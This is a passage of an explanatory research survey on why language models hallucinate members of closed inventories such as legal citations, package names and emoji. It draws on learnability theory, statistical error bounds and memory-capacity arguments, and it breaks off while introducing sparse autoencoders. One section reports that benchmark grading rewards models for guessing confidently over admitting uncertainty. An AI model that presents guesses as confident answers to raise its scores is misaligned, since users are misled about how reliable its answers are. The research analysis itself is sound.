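Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

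Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. That could be right even though *Who Checks the Citations?* found flat error rates, because lawyers may have moved to newer models or to tools that search case law since GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025. They may also be checking citations more carefully, which would reduce the number of fake citations in court even if models produced as many as before.

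The count cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses undetected errors. In some of the listed cases, AI use was never confirmed. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Hicks adds that most cases involve people representing themselves, so the database is a poor guide to how often lawyers make such mistakes.

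The total includes false claims about real decisions as well as citations to cases that do not exist. An analysis on Social Science Space of incidents up to December 2025 found that fabricated citations were the most common type, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

When courts rule on filings that cite fake cases, their decisions often name those cases. A citation in a court decision used to train a model is therefore not proof that the case exists, just as finding "teached" on web pages does not make it an accepted word. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent these fake cases.

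## Can a learner find the edge of a set from its members alone?

A court decision that identifies a case as fake is unusual, because most writing mentions only things that exist. A language model therefore learns about an inventory mainly from its members. Researchers have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s, at first to understand how children learn a grammar when adults seldom correct them.

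### Gold's game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described learning as a game between a learner and an opponent. The learner has to identify a "language", which here means any set of items, such as the sentences of English or the packages in a registry.

1. The opponent picks one set from a collection of possible sets. The learner knows the collection but not the choice.
2. The opponent presents members of the set one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats. Every member must appear eventually.
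3. After each item, the learner guesses the set. Nobody says whether the guess is right.
4. The learner wins if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

A collection of sets is learnable if a single learner, shown the members of any set in the collection in any order, eventually settles on the correct set. Gold called this identification in the limit.

Suppose the collection consists of all finite sets. The learner can succeed by always guessing the set of items it has seen so far. Once every member has appeared, that guess is correct and stays correct.

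Gold proved that adding a single infinite set to this collection makes it unlearnable. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains why, and section numbers can illustrate the argument. A code may end at any section, or its numbering may go on forever. The opponent repeats "section 1" until the learner guesses that the code has one section, then adds section 2 and repeats both until the learner guesses two, and so on. If at some stage the learner never guesses the finite code, perhaps because it has decided that the numbering never ends, the opponent repeats the same sections forever and the learner is wrong. If the learner guesses correctly at every stage, the opponent eventually presents every number, so the true set is the infinite one, and the learner never settles on it because it keeps changing its guess.

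This strategy works against every learner, whatever the learner's memory or biases. Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the possible sets relate to one another, not from the complexity of any one of them. If there were only one possible set, the learner could name it at once, however complex it was.

The infinite set can stand for a productive pattern such as *-ness*, which can keep forming new words, and a finite set can stand for a closed inventory such as the sections of a statute book. A language model isn't told which patterns are productive and which are closed, so it faces Gold's mixed case. If it treated every pattern as a list, it would correctly reject `serde_ultra` but wrongly reject "crumbliness", and if it extended every pattern, it would accept both. Gold's result means that no policy can guarantee the right answer in all such cases from members alone.

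In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of sets are learnable. Each set must have a "tell-tale", a finite sample of its members that none of its proper subsets in the collection fully contains. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess the set without risking a guess that is too large. A finite set can serve as its own tell-tale, but the infinite set of all section numbers has none, because any finite sample also fits a code that ends at the sample's highest number.

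Infinite sets can be learnable too. Suppose the possible sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because any of these sets that contains 6 also contains every multiple of 6. The learner can succeed by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far.

### Detecting hallucinations without examples of them

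Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, adapted the game to checking a language model. The opponent picks a set of true statements and a set of outputs the model can produce. A detector sees the true statements one at a time and can check whether any given statement is among the outputs. It must eventually judge correctly whether any of the outputs are false. They proved that a detector exists for a collection exactly when the collection is learnable in Gold's game, and few collections are.

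One half of the proof is simple, because a learner that has identified the true set can check the model's outputs against it one by one. For the other half, Karbasi and colleagues turn a detector into a learner. They discard every candidate set that lacks an item already seen, then give each remaining candidate to the detector as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the candidates that are too large, and the learner guesses the first one without a flag. Their example is wrong, though the theorem does not depend on it. They state that no detector exists for the sets of multiples, but those sets satisfy Angluin's condition.

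The result changes if the opponent presents every possible item, labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once an item appears that is labelled false and that the model can produce. The name `serde_ultra`, for example, will eventually appear labelled false, and the detector will then flag any model that can produce it. This method works for any collection whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

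Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited, because the proof assumes every possible error eventually gets a label, while human raters see only a tiny fraction of them. They leave open how many labels would be enough in practice.

Producing valid items is easier than judging whether any given item is valid. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite sets, a learner shown only members of one set can eventually produce only new, valid members. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that for most collections the learner cannot also cover the whole set, a result that holds for a large class of models, including those that predict the next token. A learner that also sees invalid items labelled as such can do both.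 Without those labels, it can avoid errors by staying within a safe part of the set, much as models mostly choose famous packages when the user doesn't name one.

### What "in the limit" leaves out

Gold's game has no time limit, and the learner never has to know that it has finished. With a deadline, very few collections would be learnable. Johnson points out that if two possible sets overlap, the opponent can present only their shared items until the deadline passes.

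In other ways the game is too strict. The learner must get the set exactly right whatever order the examples come in, whereas children learn from ordinary conversation and end up with a language close enough to that of the people around them. Johnson concludes that the theorem reveals little about how children learn. It also reveals little about how often a language model will be wrong, since a model that misjudged one emoji in a thousand would lose Gold's game but still be very useful.

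Gold's theorem also allows a learner to master a short list that it has seen in full, such as the set of emoji. A learner that always guesses exactly the items it has seen will eventually identify any finite set, even in the mixed case, and fails only on the infinite set. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a model treats a seahorse emoji as real.

The same argument applies to npm in principle, but not in practice. If package names have a maximum length, only finitely many names are possible, so every possible registry is finite. But the learner would still have to see millions of names, and package authors keep adding more, whereas the set in Gold's game never changes.

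### When absence is evidence

Gold's opponent can withhold a member for as long as it likes, so an item's absence doesn't show that it is outside the set. If examples instead arrive at random, a common item is unlikely to stay absent for long. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* identifies assumptions about how examples are produced as a key difference between the impossibility proofs and the statistical models that learn from positive examples.

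The psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum used this idea to explain how people learn words. Someone who hears the same new word for three Dalmatians will probably conclude that it means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", because three dogs chosen at random would hardly all be Dalmatians. This is the size principle. If each example is an independent draw from a set of size |h|, and all members are equally likely, then

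P(n examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

When a small set and a large set both contain all n examples, the likelihood ratio in favour of the small set is (size of large set / size of small set)ⁿ.

Suppose a code has 410 sections and a reader sees random citations to it. The table shows how strongly the citations favour the true length over two longer ones.

| Citations seen | 410 sections against 500 | 410 sections against 412 |
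|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.005 to 1 |
| 10 | 7.3 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 50 | About 20,400 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 500 | About 10⁴³ to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The reader multiplies these ratios by the odds held before seeing any citations to get the final odds. Fifty citations make a code of 500 sections very unlikely, but they barely count against one of 412. A learner can therefore use absence to estimate the rough extent of an inventory long before it can tell whether one particular item belongs. The question about `serde_ultra` is the harder kind, because it requires telling the real registry from the same registry with one more name. For a registry with npm's 4.2 million names, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 12.6 million random draws.

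Those draws would also have to be equally likely to produce any package, but real text mentions famous packages far more often than obscure ones. Random sampling alone doesn't solve Gold's problem. Kalavasis and colleagues' impossibility result holds even when examples are drawn at random, if a member can have any probability, however small. *Another look at indirect negative evidence* (Clark and Lappin, 2009) assumes lower bounds on the probabilities of valid sentences. If a sentence is absent for long enough, a learner can then treat it as invalid, as if an authority had said so. That assumption is reasonable for most emoji but not for npm packages, many of which hardly anyone writes about.

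### How children stop overextending a pattern

English speakers say "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled some water". They also say "the baby laughed", but not "Mom laughed the baby". Children produce sentences like that last one and later stop, although adults rarely correct them systematically. The two main explanations for why they stop both treat what children hear as indirect evidence against what they do not hear.

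According to the entrenchment account, every ordinary use of "laugh" makes an unheard use, such as "Mom laughed the baby", less acceptable. According to statistical preemption, only uses that compete for the same meaning have this effect. A child who hears "Mom made the baby laugh" learns how people describe an event that "Mom laughed the baby" could have described. Preemption extends the idea of blocking, in which the existing word "youth" prevents the use of "youngness", from words to sentences.

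Entrenchment and preemption are hard to separate because every competing use of a verb is also a use of the verb. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reviews the human evidence. In 2015 Ambridge and colleagues found an effect of entrenchment but not of preemption, although the two measures were closely correlated. Their later analysis found that both effects were reliable but could rarely be told apart. Robenalt and Goldberg compared sentences with and without an established alternative, and found the predicted frequency effect only for sentences that had one.

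When researchers teach people an artificial language, they control exactly what the learners hear. Samara and colleagues ran five such studies in 2025. All five supported preemption. Three showed no effect of entrenchment, though the studies do not rule out a smaller role for it.

This dispute matters for closed inventories because many plausible non-members, such as `serde_ultra`, have no competitor. The only indirect evidence against `serde_ultra` is entrenchment evidence, which consists of many mentions of other `serde` packages and none of this one. If learners mainly use preemption, they will learn little from it.

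### Do language models use this evidence?

Some English verbs sound wrong in the passive. People say "the meeting lasted an hour" but not "an hour was lasted by the meeting". Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, found that a language model's judgements of such verbs substantially matched people's. They then trained new models on altered text. Changing how often a verb appeared in the active rather than the passive changed the models' judgements of its passive, as entrenchment predicts. Changing the nouns that appeared with a verb, and so what the verb seemed to mean, also had an effect, but its size varied between verbs. The models used indirect evidence, but these experiments did not separate preemption from entrenchment.

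Guo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of preemption and entrenchment in 14 existing models. They measured how much higher a model's surprisal was for an unusual sentence, such as "she donated the library the books", than for the usual "she donated the books to the library". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of probability, in bits per word. They compared 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative wording with 20 equally common verbs that do not. For Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, the average difference was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 for the second. They concluded that preemption mattered much more than entrenchment.

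Guo and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 model further on altered text. Tripling the frequency of the usual form increased the difference in surprise by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual form reduced it by only 0.29 bits. Preemption predicts this asymmetry, but as they acknowledge, it could also arise because the usual form was already more common in the original training text.

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) object to this measure in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. More exposure to the usual sentence makes that sentence less surprising, so the difference can grow even if the unusual sentence becomes no less probable. They therefore measured only the probability of the unusual sentence.

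They trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, including "laugh", "cry" and "sleep", they made two versions of the text. One left out every sentence like "Mom made the baby laugh", and the other left out the same number of other uses of the verb. If preemption worked, models trained on the first version should have assigned a higher probability to "Tommy laughed Mary" than models trained on the second, because they had not seen the competing form. For most of the verbs, they assigned it a lower probability.

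Wang and colleagues propose that the models learned that the two constructions are similar, not that they compete. Verbs such as "boil" appear in both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil", so seeing a verb in one construction can count as evidence for the other. After a model trained on a sentence like "Mom made the baby laugh", its probabilities for new sentences of both types tended to move in the same direction. When they removed all 7,452 sentences of the "made the baby laugh" type, for every verb, they found a weak effect in the direction that preemption predicts.

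Even so, models trained on the full text preferred "made Mary laugh" to "laughed Mary", so they had learned the restriction somehow. Both versions of the experiment removed the same number of uses, so it tested whether competing sentences have a special role, not whether the total number of uses matters. It covered one construction in small models, and some verbs had few competing uses to remove (99 for "laugh" and 15 for "smile"). Larger models trained on more text could behave differently.

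On the whole, Leong and Linzen's result is good evidence that language models learn something from what is missing from their training data, but the evidence for preemption is weaker. None of these experiments involved a closed inventory. If models treat package names the way Wang's models treated verbs, training on more real `serde` packages could make `serde_ultra` seem more plausible.

### Stating where the list ends

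If a writer states that a list is complete, the learner doesn't have to infer where the set ends. That statement matters as much as the items, because a full list of sea-animal emoji looks just like a selection of favourites. A learner that relies on the statement can treat every unlisted item as a non-member without seeing any examples labelled as errors.

A statement that there are exactly N members also helps, because two different finite sets of the same size can't contain one another. The learner can stop once it has collected N different members, whereas Gold's learner can never determine that it has finished. If the members are numbered consecutively, the count alone can rule out an item. "The GDPR has 99 articles" rules out Article 100 even for someone who has never read the law. But knowing that there are 3,972 emoji doesn't rule out a seahorse emoji unless the learner has collected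 all 3,972.

Statements that something does not exist work like the labelled errors in Karbasi's second theorem. A rule can exclude many items at once, but each accidental gap needs its own statement. People tend to write such statements only about mistakes that someone has already made. For packages, one source of these statements is the "not found" error a programmer copies into a forum after a failed installation. That error is reliable only for the date it appeared.

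## Why would a well-trained model still accept non-members?

Two arguments give an error rate for a model that sees only the members of an inventory, which Gold's earlier theorem about learning in the limit does not. The first is statistical and concerns facts that occur too rarely in the training text for a model to learn them. The second is about memory and concerns facts that the model has read but has no room to store exactly. Both assume training text without mistakes, so the errors they predict would remain even if developers cleaned their data perfectly.

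### From checking names to producing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with a simpler task than writing text, called "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier labels each item as valid or as an error. Half of the test items are valid, sampled in proportion to how often they appear in real text. The other half are a random sample of all plausible errors. For a package registry, the valid items would be real package names and the errors would be plausible names that aren't in the registry.

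Any base model, meaning a model after pretraining but before post-training, can serve as the classifier because it gives every item a probability. The rule is to call an item valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates an item.
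- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid test items that the model's probabilities put on the wrong side of the threshold.
- |V| is the number of valid items, and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
- δ concerns the items above the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and their total share of real text.

Each kind of item makes up half of the test, so 2 × err_iiv equals the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of real text that consists of valid items below it.

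Suppose a fifth of the errors are above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a fifth of what the model generates. Suppose also that valid items below the threshold account for a tenth of real text. The model must give the items below the threshold a total probability of at least a tenth minus δ. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and none has more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the probabilities of the errors above and below the threshold gives the formula.

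With 10,000 real names and about 10 million plausible errors, |V|/|E| is 0.1%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test items and δ is 2%, at least 17.9% of the names it generates are errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the items above the threshold too little probability in total, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training would push the model to do that. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things occur, and a small δ is a weak form of calibration. Post-training can reduce calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

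The bound therefore does not make errors inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers could answer the questions in the database and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

### Facts that occur only once

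To get a number from the bound, one needs to know how often the model would misclassify items. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found a way to estimate the resulting error rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A person's birthday is an example, since a model that has never read it cannot work it out. The estimate depends on the singleton rate:

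singleton rate = (training examples whose fact occurs exactly once) / (all training examples of that kind)

Suppose a training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person, a singleton rate of 20%. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays have not yet appeared. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for birthdays it has not seen. Nothing in the text indicates those dates, so almost all of that probability goes to wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

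Their full theorem allows for questions and for "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N takes off almost 12 percentage points when there are a million examples, but only about 1.5 when there are 100 million. In the second case, a singleton rate of 20% means an error rate of at least 18%, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher.

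Baayen's P, the share of an affix's occurrences that are words seen only once, has the same form as the singleton rate. But a speaker who uses a productive suffix to form a new word usually coins an acceptable one, while a model that follows a naming pattern to form a new package name has probably named a package that does not exist.

### A repeated list has no singletons

If every emoji occurs many times in the training text, the singleton rate is zero and the right-hand side of the theorem is negative. Because an error rate cannot be below zero, the theorem then sets no minimum. It therefore cannot explain why a model would accept a seahorse emoji.

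Language models were notorious for inventing titles of books and articles. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for this, because publishers, authors and indexes mention nearly every article more than once. They suggested that limited capacity might be one of the other causes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors in pretraining, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

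The argument is stronger for package registries. Many of npm's 4.2 million packages must occur once or never in a model's training text. This fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that models fail far more often on functions that are rare in public code. But nobody outside the companies that develop the leading models can calculate the singleton rate for packages, because those companies do not publish their training text.

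For statutes, the term |V|/|E| can make the bound useless. If a code has 410 sections and people might plausibly cite any number up to 500, there are 410 valid items and 90 errors. The ratio is about 4.6, so the bound is negative no matter how badly the model classifies the items.

The bound is also uninformative for planted-name tests that ask whether an item exists. These questions have only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E_c| equals 2, which is more than any singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. With two choices, it shows only that a model errs at least as often as the best classifier one could make by applying a threshold to a model of the same type. This gives no numerical error rate unless one already knows how well such models can represent the list. The singleton argument therefore applies to names a model invents spontaneously,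 and does not explain why a model accepts `serde_ultra` when a user mentions it.

### Testing the link in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models whose training data they controlled, starting with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some records more than others. As the rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

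The 50% at the top of the range is consistent with the theory, because the minimum is the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration, and miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect, since the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

They then trained four language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. These models also learned faster and produced fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower. In another experiment, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each during the last stage of training. The small T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving slowly.

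Repetition at the end of training helped the T5 models but made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. For GPT-2, repetition at the start reduced hallucination by 8–10%. The theory does not predict this effect of timing. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the 40% figure may not apply to them.

Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making the model overconfident about some facts, so that it produces those more often and facts it has barely learned less often. A coding model that mostly recommends famous packages would avoid inventing packages in the same way, but it would not get any better at telling whether an obscure package exists.

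Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to items absent from its training text. They assume that real items are rare among the plausible ones, and that nothing distinguishes an unseen real item from an unseen false one. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the maximum number of real items and |U| is the number of unseen items.

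If a model gives some probability to an unseen item, the chance that the item is real is at most K/|U|, which is about 0.1% for 10,000 real names among 10 million. More training text doesn't help as long as the model still gives probability to unseen items.

Here, a model "hallucinates" if it gives an error even a tiny probability. Language models normally give every string some probability, so the result does not imply that errors are common. Das and Srivastava's bound on the rate is more informative. In the same example, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen names goes to false ones. A model could avoid this by producing only names in its training text, but then it would never suggest a real package missing from that text.

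The assumption that unseen items are all alike is only partly true of closed inventories. A model can learn to exclude package names with spaces, for instance, but it often has little evidence for telling unseen real names from invented ones that follow the same rules. Das and Srivastava's experiments don't test whether the assumption holds for closed inventories, because they used customer reviews and asked judges only whether a generated text could be a review.

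Some researchers have argued from the theory of computation that every language model must give wrong answers to infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, given enough good training data, the total probability of those inputs can be as close to zero as one likes. The argument from computation hardly matters for a closed inventory, because the list is finite and an ordinary program can look up every item.

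### Does grading reward guessing?

Post-training could teach a base model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who try to raise these scores will tend to produce models that guess.

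As a remedy, they propose including a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. For example, a threshold of 90% deducts nine points for a wrong answer, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

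Changing the rewards during training seems to work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" in reinforcement learning can greatly reduce wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Merely stating the scoring rule in the prompt has been less effective. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstained would have. Moon tested 12 versions of four smaller open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold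 from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording of the instructions and hardly at all to the penalty for a mistake.

The grading argument explains why models seldom say "I don't know", but not why they accept non-members. "There is no such package" is also a definite answer and can earn full marks, so a model whose best guess was that `serde_ultra` does not exist would score best by saying so. Grading favours acceptance only when the test contains few non-members, because a model can then treat every name as real and almost always be right. Coding benchmarks probably contain few non-members. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tasks from real software projects and checks whether a change to a program passes the program's tests.

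### How much memory does a list need?

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) assume that a model has seen every member and may treat everything else as a non-member. This removes the statistical difficulty, so the only remaining obstacle is limited memory. Deciding whether a candidate is on the list under this limit is called membership testing. Programmers have long used a compact method for this, the Bloom filter, which never rejects a member but accepts some non-members.

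Memory is measured in bits, each of which can record one yes-or-no choice. Guo and Li consider lists that are very short compared with the number of plausible names. A tester that accepts every member and a fraction q of the non-members needs at least

log₂(1/q) bits per member

Whatever the length of the names, limiting false acceptances to one non-member in 32 therefore takes five bits per member, and each further bit per member halves the number of false acceptances.

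A thought experiment shows where the formula comes from. A tester has a numbered series of random sets, each containing one in 32 of all plausible names, which anyone can regenerate without storing them. The tester searches for a set that contains every member of the list. Each member is in a given set with probability 1/32, so all n members are in it with probability (1/32)ⁿ. The tester must therefore search about 32ⁿ sets, and writing down the number of the right one takes about 5n bits. The tester then accepts every name in that set, including about one in 32 of the non-members.

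Language models can also express degrees of confidence. Guo and Li worked out the best strategy for a model with limited memory that reports a confidence x that a name is on the list. The penalty is −ln x if the name is a member and −ln(1 − x) if it is not, so it is very large for confident mistakes. For a given amount of memory, the only optimal strategy is to give every member the same high confidence, most non-members zero, and the remaining fraction q of non-members exactly the same confidence as the members. A shortage of memory therefore leads the optimal model to accept some non-members, rather than to forget members or be moderately unsure about many names.

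A tester that has stored only the number identifying one of the random sets can tell that any name outside that set is not on the list, so it should give those names zero confidence. It has no information to distinguish members from non-members inside the set, so it must give them all the same confidence. Any confidence threshold strict enough to reject the non-members in the set would also reject every member.

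### 10,000 members among 10 million names

Suppose an inventory contains 10,000 of 10 million plausible names, leaving 9.99 million non-members. The best possible tester that stores five bits per member, or about six kilobytes in all, accepts one non-member in 32. It would therefore accept about 312,000 non-members, or 31 for every real member.

The tester can reduce this number without more memory if it is willing to reject some members. If it rejects a share r of the members and accepts a share a of the non-members, Guo and Li's minimum becomes

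(1 − r) × log₂((1 − r)/a) + r × log₂(r/(1 − a)) bits per member

When r is zero, this equals log₂(1/a). The table applies the formula to the example, with memory fixed at five bits per member.

| Members wrongly rejected | Non-members wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| None | About 312,000 |
| 1,000 (10%) | About 148,000 |
| 2,000 (20%) | About 70,000 |

Rejecting a tenth of the members more than halves the false acceptances. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often people ask about items that don't exist. If nearly all questions concern real items, users will notice the false rejections far more often than the drop in false acceptances.

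A more cautious setting makes a model accept fewer invented items but reject more real ones, and only more stored information can reduce both kinds of error. Similarly, in the earlier *PhantomBench* tests, models that abstained more often on invented items also tended to abstain more often on real ones. Those tests cannot show that too little stored information was the reason, because a model that stores plenty of information but uses it badly would face the same trade-off.

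According to the formula, 23 bits per member reduces the expected number of false acceptances to about one. That is 230,000 bits in total, or some 29 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. Even a perfect list needs less than that. The formula assumes that members are very rare among the names the tester accepts, which is no longer true when there is only one false acceptance. Recording exactly which 10,000 of the 10 million names are members takes about 11.4 bits per member, or 14 kilobytes.

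Guo and Li state that a tester needs unlimited memory to eliminate false acceptances, unless it rejects everything. This holds when the number of plausible names grows without limit. When the number of names is fixed, as in this example, the memory needed is finite and can be small.

### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

To test the theorem's prediction on real models, Guo and Li generated 15,145 random strings of 15 letters and trained small models, with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, to recognise them. Each round of training included every member and an equal number of new random non-members, all correctly labelled. The trained models still assigned a visible share of non-members the same high confidence as members.

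Guo and Li estimated how much information the models had stored by comparing their confidence scores for members and non-members. The models had stored about 12% more than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made, so they used their memory quite efficiently. When Guo and Li increased the penalty for errors on members, the models recognised more members but also accepted many more non-members.

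They then trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters, to learn either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books. They made convincing non-members by keeping the first four digits of real ISBNs, choosing the next eight at random and calculating the correct final check digit. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained at most 208,896 added ones.

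Across 12 runs, the model stored 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum. In one ISBN run, it stored about 3.4 bits per number, and even a perfect tester with that much memory would accept about 9% of non-members. The ISBN results were in the same range as those for random numbers. Pretraining sped up learning but did not reduce the memory needed, which makes sense because the invented ISBNs followed the same pattern as the real ones.

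These experiments confirm that models with limited memory make the predicted kind of error, but they do not show that a full-sized model is short of memory when it accepts an invented package. The ISBN task also differed from checking a real inventory because a genuine ISBN counted as a non-member if it was outside the 10,000 sampled as members.

### What does training give a model reason to store?

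The small models stored close to two bits per parameter, in line with earlier research on random data. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could hold about 1.75 gigabytes, and the 29 kilobytes in the example would use less than 0.002% of that. The full list of 3,972 emoji would need about 11 kilobytes at 23 bits each. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain errors on short lists.

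Limited capacity isn't an obvious explanation for long lists either. If there are a trillion plausible names for npm packages, storing npm's 4.2 million real names at 40 bits each would take about 21 megabytes, or roughly 1% of the same model's capacity. That is possible in principle, although a model has many other things to learn.

The acceptance rates suggest that models use far less information than this. The five largest models in Dasu and colleagues' study wrote baseless code for 87% of the requests that named an invented npm package. If those models accept nearly all real packages, a membership test could match that performance by storing 0.2 bits per package. The models may well store more than that but not use it, because a user who names a package implies that it exists.

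Guo and Li argue that the memory available for a particular list is much smaller than a model's total memory, for two reasons. Common training methods discourage memorisation of individual examples, and general patterns such as grammar take priority because they improve predictions across far more text. The added parameters in the Qwen experiment each held only 0.17 to 0.27 bits, about a tenth as much as parameters in the small models.

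They also cite work by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. Their largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in the training text. Guo and Li attribute these errors to limited capacity. Yet at two bits per parameter, the model could have held more than 1,200 bits per profile, probably far more than a short profile contains. How often a person appeared seems to have mattered more than the model's capacity.

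Learning exactly where a list ends reduces a model's pretraining loss only slightly. Suppose that whenever a text is about to mention a package, the model gives non-members a total probability of 2%. If it moved that 2% to real names in proportion to their current probabilities, each real name would become about 1.02 times as likely. This would reduce the loss by only 0.03 bits per mention, and mentions would be rare for an inventory that people seldom write about. The 2% still matters to users, because one in 50 packages that the model names would not exist.

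The reward for answering a planted-name question correctly is smaller still. Guo and Li trained their models on a labelled non-member for every member, which directly rewarded the models for rejecting names. Training on ordinary text provides almost no such reward. Each use of the whale emoji trains a model to make that emoji more likely, but little in the text would train it to store the fact that there is no walrus emoji, even if it has ample capacity.

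## How and when does a model come to represent which names are real?

Training on ordinary text does little to make a model store where a list ends, but it does reward the model for registering whether it can recall anything about a name. Since 2024, researchers have found such signals inside several models. A signal like this could keep a model from accepting an invented name such as `serde_ultra`, if the signal responds to the right names and the model uses it when answering.

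A language model turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the row through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates new numbers from the row and adds them to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward components store much of what the model has learned about the world. A token's numbers define a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for a property, such as whether a text has a positive or negative tone.

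A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that helps researchers find these directions. It learns to rewrite each state x of the residual stream as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

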